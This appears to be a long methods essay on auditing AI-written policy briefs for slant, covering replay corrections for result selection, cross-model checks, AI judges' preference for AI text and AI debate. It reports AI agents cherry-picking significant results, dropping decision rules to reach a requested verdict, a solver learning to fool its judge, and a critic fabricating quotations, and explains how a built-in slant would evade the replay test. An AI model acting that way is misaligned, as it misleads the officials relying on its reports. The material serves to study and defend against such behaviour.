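Suppose a brief reports a p-value of 0.03. In 1,000 datasets with no effect, the analysis would give 0.03 or less in about 30. If the agent chooses this analysis in 24.2% of those 30 datasets but in only 10% of all 1,000, the multiplier is 2.42. The agent then reports the analysis about 100 times, and about 7.3 of these reports have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is 2.42 × 0.03, or about 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

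An auditor can't collect 1,000 new datasets, so she estimates the multiplier from parts of the one she has:

1. She draws many random subsamples, for example a tenth of the records each, and runs the agent's original code on every one.
2. She sorts them into a favourable group, where the code gives a p-value of u or less, and a group with the rest.
3. She resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with a new subsample each time, often for hundreds of runs.
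4. She records how often it chooses the original analysis again, as a share a₁ of the runs in the favourable group and a₀ of the runs in the other.

If there is no effect, a share u of datasets is favourable, so the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis is u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀. This gives

corrected p = u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]

The multiplier of 2.42 comes from a real test with a smaller p-value. The economists asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare, in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. It reported that countries with more immigrants show less support for helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. In replays it chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value was 0.0299, so the finding remained significant. The multiplier depends on the p-value at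 which the auditor calculates it, so she can't reuse it for another result.

In the economists' trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated data, and from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published studies with a made-up or reshuffled treatment. But it also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the replay test about half the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%.

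Replays are expensive too. The economists used up to 640 for each simulated result. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 640 replays would cost about $1,100 for one number in a brief.

### Whether a test for significance detects a direction

A system that selects results for statistical significance isn't necessarily slanted. It may exaggerate the benefits of grants in one brief and their failures in the next. The think tank example seems to fit this pattern. The client favoured immigration, but the agent led with a finding that the client's opponents would welcome because, according to the agent's log, that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". In repeated runs on the full data, 13 of 20 agents working for the pro-immigration client led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 working for an anti-immigration client.

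*Inference after coding agents* does not discuss whether its test would detect an agent's preference for results in one direction. Judging from its formula and experiments, the test seems to detect such a preference only when the agent acts on it by choosing among results it has seen.

An appendix describes agents that followed fixed rules for choosing among 108 regressions on immigration and welfare. One rule was to report a named regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. Under this rule, the multiplier was 14.31, and the p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.366. Another rule was to report the same regression whatever the result. Its multiplier was exactly 1, so the p-value didn't change, even though that regression was the most negative of the 108 on the full data. A supplier who built a hostile specification into a system would therefore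 pass the replay test.

The m-value would detect that case. No other regression among the 108 is as negative as the most negative one, so its m-value relative to this menu is 2/108, or about 0.02. The think tank finding shows the opposite pattern. Its multiplier was clearly above 1, but its m-value among 811 other analyses was 0.23, because many agents had found similar results.

The replay test can also barely detect slant toward a finding of no effect. A corrected p-value can't exceed 1, so the multiplier can't exceed 1/u, which is about 1.7 for a reported p-value of 0.6. An agent that avoids significant results would have a multiplier below 1. An opponent of grants who wanted the brief to find no effect could therefore go undetected.

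An auditor could probably adapt the test by using a one-sided p-value to sort the subsamples by whether they favour grants. If the agent kept its analysis when grants looked good and dropped it when grants looked equally bad, she would have evidence of a slant towards grants. The economists have not tried this version, and it would still miss a slant built into every run.

### When the verdict changes and the estimates don't

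Some slant enters after the regressions are run, when an agent states its verdict. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The stated belief barely moved the agents' estimates and didn't clearly change their verdicts. In a separate condition, the researchers told both agents to select the results that most closely aligned with the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that chance could explain. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

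Under the confirming prompt, Claude Code mostly reached a verdict of support by leaving out the rule for deciding the verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated a rule, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Only 8 of 20 did under the confirming prompt. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule then ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt.

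An auditor could rerun all those regressions and get the same numbers, and the conclusion on the front page could still be misleading. To check it, she has to apply one rule to all the estimates and see whether the conclusion follows. If 3 of 12 specifications show a significant benefit from heat pump grants, "the evidence supports grants" is a poor summary even though all 12 numbers are correct. Committing to a rule before the analysis would leave the system less room to choose which conclusion to report.

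The stable estimates don't entirely rule out selection among the numbers, either. The researchers averaged all the estimates within a run, so an agent that fitted the same models but chose a different one for its headline result would look unchanged. Miao and colleagues looked at the headline result, where selection has its full effect.

### Where reruns fail

A replayed agent has the same training as the original. If the compiling system tends to use before-and-after comparisons, its replays will too, and the brief's estimate will fall in the middle of theirs. Using another company's model for the comparison helps only to the extent that the two models don't share that tendency.

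The agents also decide which analyses count as plausible, and their range differs from that of human researchers. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code's preferred specification put the stock and flow of immigrants into the same regression. None of the 342 models from a sample of 20 human teams did that. A quarter of those teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. An m-value based on the agents' analyses could therefore make a common human choice look unusual. An expert could add the missing specifications, but her own views would then influence the range.

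Both methods also take the dataset as given, so they can't show that the system left out unfavourable studies before the analysis began unless the auditor also repeats the search.

The replay correction assumes that the user wrote the prompt without reference to the data. Users often read an answer, reword the question and try again. If an official tries five wordings and each has an independent 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is about 23%. An auditor can't learn about the four wordings he abandoned by replaying the one he kept. She would need the session logs to find them.

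The correction has limits that matter for official statistics. It requires independent units, such as households, and the published method does not cover time series, such as monthly heat pump installations. The agent must also describe its own analysis accurately, so that the auditor can recognise the same choice in a replay, and must repeat that choice often enough in replays to be counted. In the simulated trials, 19 of 99 original analyses never recurred in 640 replays, so the economists could not estimate the multiplier for them.

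Finally, the auditor needs the original model. Suppliers update and withdraw models, and a successor may behave quite differently. If a brief was slanted because someone had given Claude Sonnet 4.6 a political persona, rerunning the same prompt on Sonnet 5.5 would probably show no slant, and the auditor might wrongly clear the brief. A ministry that wants this check should therefore run the replays while it can still use the model that wrote the brief.

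## The view that several AI models can check one another

An auditor who can no longer run the model that wrote a brief can still give the same task to other models. If three models from different companies read the same 25 studies of heat pump grants and one consistently reports larger effects, she has a lead without needing anyone's logs or code.

The method is also cheap. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 pieces of data from eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. The two models together cost $3.22, and the slower one took 36 minutes. A ministry could afford to run such a check on every brief, but could pay for blind human extraction on only a few.

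A second model catches some of the errors that only the first one makes. Both models were fully right in 315 of the 384 fields, and only one was fully right in another 24. (According to the paper's abstract, at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, but the paper's tables add up to 339 fields, or 88%.) In 28 of the remaining 45, both models were partly right, and the researchers counted nearly all of these as agreement, so an auditor who looked only at disagreements would have missed them.

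Disagreement between models does help people find the answers that need checking. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 22 facts about each of 91 brain-imaging papers. When all four agreed, their answer matched the experts' 85.8% of the time. The rate fell to 52.7% when three agreed and 29.6% when only two did. Many of the mismatches were differences in wording, and counting answers with the same meaning as matches raised the rate for unanimous answers to 95.3%. When all four models differed, one of them had the right meaning in 96% of cases, so a person would usually only have to choose among their answers.

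### Compiling the evidence several times

A comparison that can say something about slant has four steps:

1. The auditor sets the question, the eligibility criteria and the rule for choosing figures, as she would for human extractors.
2. At least two systems from other developers search for studies and extract the figures, without seeing the brief or one another's work. (Having the models argue with each other is a different method.)
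3. She matches the results item by item, treating "12%" and "0.12" as the same answer, and lists the studies that only some systems included.
4. A rule that she fixed in advance decides which items people must check.

Sanlier and colleagues simulated several rules for deciding how closely to review the models' answers. One rule accepts unanimous answers, requires a quick check when three of four models agree, and requires a full review otherwise. It saves about 59% of the work if a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, and still more than 50% if a quick check takes half the effort.

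Using one rule for all items would be a mistake, though. Unanimous answers matched the experts' wording 96.6% of the time for simple items, but 38.1% for complex ones about a study's methods. Only 21 complex items had unanimous answers, so the second figure is rough. In a brief on grants, deciding on a study's main estimate is probably a complex item, and slant can easily enter there.

An escalation rule can make a brief more accurate without making it less slanted. Suppose 80 of a brief's 400 figures are wrong. The compiling system alone makes 60 of these errors, and they cancel out. Every system makes the other 20, and each overstates the effect of grants by 2 points. Reviewers correct the 60 errors on which the systems disagree and never look at the 20 on which they agree. The number of errors falls by three quarters, but the mean signed error across all 400 figures is still +0.1 points.

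People therefore also need to check a random sample of the unanimous items. When answers were judged by meaning, 4.7% of the unanimous ones in the brain-imaging test were wrong. At that rate, an auditor would have to check about 425 unanimous items to find the 20 errors needed to detect an 80 to 20 split, so she would have to combine samples from several briefs.

She should also record which system gave the higher figure in each disagreement. If the brief's figures average 0.3 points higher than a second system's, and chance can't explain the gap, at least one of the two systems leans. As with human extractors, the comparison doesn't show which one. The gap is large when the systems lean in opposite directions, as the two models that labelled hate speech and offensive tweets did, and absent when they lean equally in the same direction.

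### What averaging removes

Suppose k checkers each make errors with variance σ². Let r be the error correlation, which measures how far two checkers tend to be wrong on the same items in the same direction, and suppose it is the same for every pair. The variance of their average error has k terms from the individual checkers and k(k − 1) terms from the pairs:

variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

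With independent errors, r is zero and the variance falls to σ²/k. With r equal to 1, the average is no better than a single checker. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent checkers that would do equally well:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the correlation r between any two models' errors is 0.77, the average of three models has 0.85 times the error variance of one model, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent checkers. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 1.3.

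Voting has a similar limit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a growing committee eventually gets an item right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong on it. But if something about an item makes every member more likely to be wrong than right, adding members makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If 5% of the items in a brief are like that, the committee's error rate approaches 5% as it grows.

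A slant that all the models share does not shrink at all. If each checker's error is a common slant b plus its own noise, then

average error = b + average noise

Adding more checkers reduces the noise but doesn't change the shared bias, b. For example, if three systems overstate the effect of grants by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points, their average is 1 point too high. An auditor who compares only the systems' outputs sees that they differ by at most 0.4 points, and may conclude that the figure is fairly reliable.

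Error correlation doesn't measure this shared slant, because the calculation first subtracts each system's mean error. If two systems both add a point to every estimate and their other mistakes are unrelated, their error correlation is zero. To find a shared slant, the auditor needs a reference sample from which to calculate each system's mean signed error.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now dated, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. All three also overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 0.118 (GPT-4o), 0.071 (Claude) and 0.140 (Gemini). Averaging their forecasts therefore gave probabilities about 0.110 too high, a larger bias than Claude's alone.

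The 0.77 correlation shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Every model's error is measured against the same yes-or-no outcome, which makes the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, will have an error correlation of about 0.96. This effect doesn't explain the models' shared lean towards "yes", which matters more to an auditor looking for slant.

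### How often models make the same mistake

One way to avoid that problem is to look at which wrong answer a model picks. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), testing 71 models, roughly of the Llama 3.2 generation and older, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

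Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance. They also tested nine models as judges, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen2.5 model 41%.

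A model that judges answers without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A ministry that used one model to grade another's brief would probably get too favourable a grade.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

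Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If three models err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the reference answers are wrong, all three models will usually be marked wrong on that 3%. This alone produces an error correlation of about 0.33. A faulty key inflates the correlation more when the models are more accurate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a more reliable reference, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 items were false contradictions, so the errors also had a direction. If a panel with this tendency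 sorted studies by whether they contradict a claim about grants, it would find too much contradiction, and the agreement among its members would make the result look reliable.

| Study | Models | Error correlation | Worth in independent checkers | Limit with more such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 older frontier models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
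| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Adding models with more independent errors doesn't help much if those models are bad at the task. The last row suggests mixing frontier and small models, whose errors in that test had a correlation of only 0.07 with each other. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

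The same difficulty appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one was right.

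This comparison slightly understates the value of voting. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, the weakest scored 0.577, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. An auditor who didn't know which model was best would have done well to use the vote. To find the best model, she would need questions with known answers, and she could then use that model alone.

Voting works better when the models' wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win even if each model finds it less than half the time. Suppose five systems read a study whose main estimate is 3.2 points. If two report 3.2 and the others report 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4, the most common answer is correct. But if the other three all take a more flattering 4.1 from the abstract, 4.1 wins. Voting therefore removes careless misreadings much more reliably than it removes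 a tendency the models share.

Correlated votes also cause false alarms if the auditor counts each one as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of their data and tested whether ten small models significantly preferred one set of answers. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. An auditor who compares a brief with three other systems on 100 figures should average the three differences for each figure and base her test on those 100 averages.

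### The preference for AI-written text

Asking a second model whether the finished brief is better than one written by a person would be a poor test, because AI judges tend to favour AI-written text.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human and machine summaries of news stories and how-to articles, collecting over 94,000 judgments. The summaries were about the same length, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The models rarely chose the human summary, even when the alternative came from a model with only a billion parameters. This preference was strongest when the two summaries had little wording in common. The researchers didn't ask people which summaries were better, so the models may sometimes have been right to prefer the machine summary.

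Two other experiments did include human judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), readers found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several criteria. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, published in 2025, five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

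An auditor can't assume that switching to a judge from another company removes the bias towards model-written text, because different companies' models may share it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from Laurito's experiment and found that nearly all of the preference for model-written text was common to the five models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models' extra preference for their own text was only about 2 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 5). Newer models may have different preferences.

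She can mostly avoid this preference by comparing extracted figures and labels instead of asking which brief is better. It might still matter when a system rates its sources. If grant agencies draft their reports with AI and disappointed householders write their own letters, a model could rate the agencies' evidence more highly because of the prose. These experiments don't test that case.

### Whether different models lean differently

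Defenders of this method can reply that an auditor should choose models that have less in common. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat separately check each claim in a news summary against retrieved evidence. The system uses models from different families because two from the same family may accept the same unsupported claims. The frontier results above show that models from different companies don't necessarily make different errors, but the developer does seem to matter on some political questions.

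*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that China's DeepSeek kept to pro-Chinese-government positions on all four relevant issues, whatever the prompt. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares 14 models' attitudes to China and France and traces their lean to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when its developer teaches it how to respond. A ministry with a brief on trade with China would therefore have good reason to compare a Chinese system with a Western one.

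Having models check one another is less likely to help with a domestic question such as heat pump grants. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites several studies in which models converged on similar political positions. In one, 96.3% of models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. If a shared lean like that affects how models summarise evidence on subsidies, comparing more models won't reveal it.

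Changing the language of the question may vary the answers more than changing the model. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language, and the pattern was similar in three models. *It's the humans, not the data* found that all four Chinese-made models in its sample became less favourable to China when prompted in French. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 15 models in 33 languages in which changing the language shifted the models' measured politics more than assigning them a nationality did, but it notes an exception among Western European languages. Running the same system in two languages takes little extra work, so it is worth trying for a brief on a contested topic.

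All of this evidence concerns the opinions models express. The auditor needs to know whether systems from different developers make different signed errors when they extract figures from studies, and the evidence doesn't show that they do.

Using different models also can't make up for a shared gap in the sources. If every system searches OpenAlex and Overton, they will all miss the failed grant schemes that agencies never wrote up. An auditor could give each system a different collection, such as consumer complaints or local newspapers, and see whether the conclusion changes. Some differences would only reflect what each collection covers, so a person would have to work out which ones mattered.

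## The view that an opponent should argue against the brief

When several systems vote on a figure, a wrong figure wins if most of them make the same mistake. On the adversarial view, the auditor should ignore the count and let a system that disagrees argue its case. If the others took a flattering estimate from a study's abstract, the dissenting system only has to point to the main estimate in the results table, and a judge who opens the paper will see that the dissenter is right.

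In an adversarial check, the auditor tells a critic to find the strongest evidence that the brief is slanted. A defender answers each charge, and a judge decides which to uphold. For the heat pump brief, the critic might charge that the system left out a study of 900 households that found no benefit from grants. The defender might reply that the study had no comparison group. The judge then checks the study against the eligibility criteria that the auditor set in advance and upholds or dismisses the charge. An ordinary reviewer only has to say whether a report looks sound, and reviewers passed most of the slanted analyses in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

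### Why exposing slant should be easier than defending it

AI debate began as a way to train AI systems. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems compete to convince a human judge, so that people could supervise systems whose answers they can't check on their own. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The claim is plausible because a misleading brief has to hold up everywhere, while the critic needs to find only one weak point that the judge can check. The judge would have to repeat the search to confirm that 25 studies represent a literature fairly. But if the critic gives her a list of 15 eligible studies that the brief omits, she can check it in a day or two.

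Having an opponent argue against the brief works only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one that sounds good. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge in the original debate proposal votes against any debater caught in a lie, so the best debaters should never lie. But a slanted brief may contain no lies. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims the judge hears.

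The evidence also has to allow a short check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that in some debates, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. A defender could justify the brief's estimate with a long chain of statistical adjustments that contains a mistake. If the critic can't find the mistake, the defender wins the point. The critic also has to know about the flaw and have a reason to raise it.

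Slant adds a difficulty because the weak point may be a pattern across many choices. Suppose the system took the higher of two published estimates in 18 of 25 studies. The defender can justify each choice, so the critic has to argue that random choices would produce 18 or more only about 2% of the time. But a critic can find patterns in a fair brief too. If it tries 20 independent patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing in such a brief, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. When a brief has enough figures, the auditor should show the critic half of them and test any pattern it reports on the other half.

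### What debate does to people's judgments

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people have strong opinions about, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptics. Each judge first called a claim true or false. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a comparison session, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. After either kind of session, the judge answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

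After a debate, 70.1% of the judges' answers were right, compared with 60.0% after a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantages differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the difference is not evidence that debate works better on people with mainstream views. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

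A minister who reads one brief is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser. Judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when the adviser argued for it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar topics. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend one statement each. Before the debate, they asked people a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had achieved controlled fusion on Earth. The study had 507 participants in several set-ups, and 92 of them, working alone, judged a debate on the statements it covered. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 changed to the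 right one. Among 80 people with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose by 16 points.

| Study | Judges' prior belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
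| Carro and colleagues | Right about the topic | 61.7% to 70.2% | 60.4% to 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Wrong about the topic | 20.0% to 44.4% | 37.5% to 34.4% |

In the second study, people who were wrong about the topic gained the most from debate, but they still ended up less accurate than a coin toss. An official convinced that grants work might likewise move towards the evidence and still dismiss a valid charge.

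The debate group also started about 10 points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by 8.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the difference could be due to chance. Their gains differ by 18.8 points, just over two standard errors. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is therefore stronger in the COVID-19 study.

#### When presentation moves the verdict

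Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked whether a side can win votes by the way it argues. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of these, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. They did this equally often for the true and the false accusation. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

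Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues first tried the rewritten debates on six AI judges and kept only the debates that moved at least one judge towards the rewritten side and none away from it. None of the four kinds of rewriting they tested had a significant effect on its own.

The reported effect of speaking order was larger. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. But each story had a fixed order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder.

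These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because debate can improve on a single adviser and still be open to manipulation. The first two experiments compared debate with a single adviser. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another, so their results don't show whether a single adviser would have been better or worse. The 8.6-point shift is still worrying. The tasks were different, but the shift is larger than the 6.9 points that judges in the COVID-19 study gained from debate, so a skilful defender of a slanted brief might cancel out a benefit of that size.

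An auditor can reduce the influence of presentation by giving each charge and reply the same plain format and word limit, and by varying which side the judges read first. She should also ask judges to name the evidence behind each decision. In the detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations. Better judges may simply pay more attention to evidence, so requiring judges to cite it might improve accuracy by less than this difference.

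Using several judges may help too. Carro and colleagues combined the separate answers of three people who read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers. The accuracy of the combined answers rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When other participants discussed the debate in groups before answering again, the discussion did not improve accuracy. A ministry could therefore have three officials rule on each charge separately and count their votes.

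### When the judge is an AI model

The studies disagree about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues found that every AI judge they tried did better with debate than with a single adviser. Copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, which was higher than the participants' own accuracy.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still far more accurate than the human judges, probably because they already knew many of the facts. The title's claim that weaker AI models don't correct themselves is therefore too broad. Results were worse when the researchers gave a judge a false belief about the topic, with GPT-5.2's accuracy falling from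 16.7% to 5.6% after debate, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

The disagreement may arise because debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, as Carro and colleagues suggest. The debaters in the COVID-19 study had reference documents to cite. If so, debate is promising for audits of slant, because an omitted study is new information for the judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The critic agreed or disagreed with each answer before the judge assessed it. This improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic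 was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had responded. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that before relying on an AI judge, an auditor should test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in that experiment. For a brief, one written list of charges with one reply to each is probably enough, provided the judge opens the source every time.

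### Finding what the brief left out

A critic that has only the brief can question its wording and arithmetic, but it can't name a missing study unless it recalls one from training. It therefore has to run its own search.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* how much access to sources can matter. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested how many each of twelve AI reviewing systems found. Some of the errors misrepresented a cited paper. Their own system, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of these in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, while three systems that weren't required to retrieve anything found 58 to 60%. The researchers think this is because the models had better knowledge of the machine-learning literature.

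An evaluation of a local grant scheme is likely to be even less familiar to a model than an astrophysics paper, so retrieval should matter for the heat pump brief. But these figures don't measure how well a critic finds omitted studies, because every planted citation error concerned a paper the text cited. The choice of critic also matters. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the planted astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

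The critic should search before it sees the brief's list of studies, as should people who repeat a search for the auditor. It should also run on a different model from the defender. In both the COVID-19 study and the one by Carro and colleagues, a single model played both debaters, which did little harm because the researchers told each side which answer to defend. In an audit, nobody can tell the critic which study is missing. If two searches each overlook 20% of eligible studies and their gaps are unrelated, only 4% of the studies will be missing from both, but two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 20%. Because models from different companies also share many errors, a librarian's search would be a better safeguard for an important decision.

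### Critics that object to everything

An opponent with an incentive to object will also object to sound briefs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems as both solver and critic, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The critic's reward rose when the judge rejected the solution.

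Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. But the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, and rarely did by the end. It had learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of the problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, the critic also made up quotations. An auditor who pays a contractor for each charge that the judge upholds would create a similar incentive.

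Instructions alone can have a milder version of this effect. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), adding instructions to the prompt made models more sceptical of every legal citation they checked. They caught more wrong citations, but their false alarm rate rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

A false objection damages the brief if the defender accepts it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that attacked a correct answer of 17 with a confident but mistaken geometrical argument. The model that had written the answer then changed it to 7. Nobody should change the brief until the judge has upheld the objection, even if the defender concedes.

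#### Critics for both directions

If the auditor asks only for evidence that the brief favours grants, she will probably get a list even when the brief is fair. She should therefore assign a second critic to argue that the brief is unfair to grants, and give both critics the same model, tools, time and word limit.

Suppose the judge upholds 12 charges that the brief favours grants and 3 that it is unfair to them. If valid charges were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. But twelve trivial corrections might change the main estimate less than adding one omitted trial, so the auditor should also correct the brief for all 15 charges and see how far the estimate moves.

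#### Sound briefs as controls

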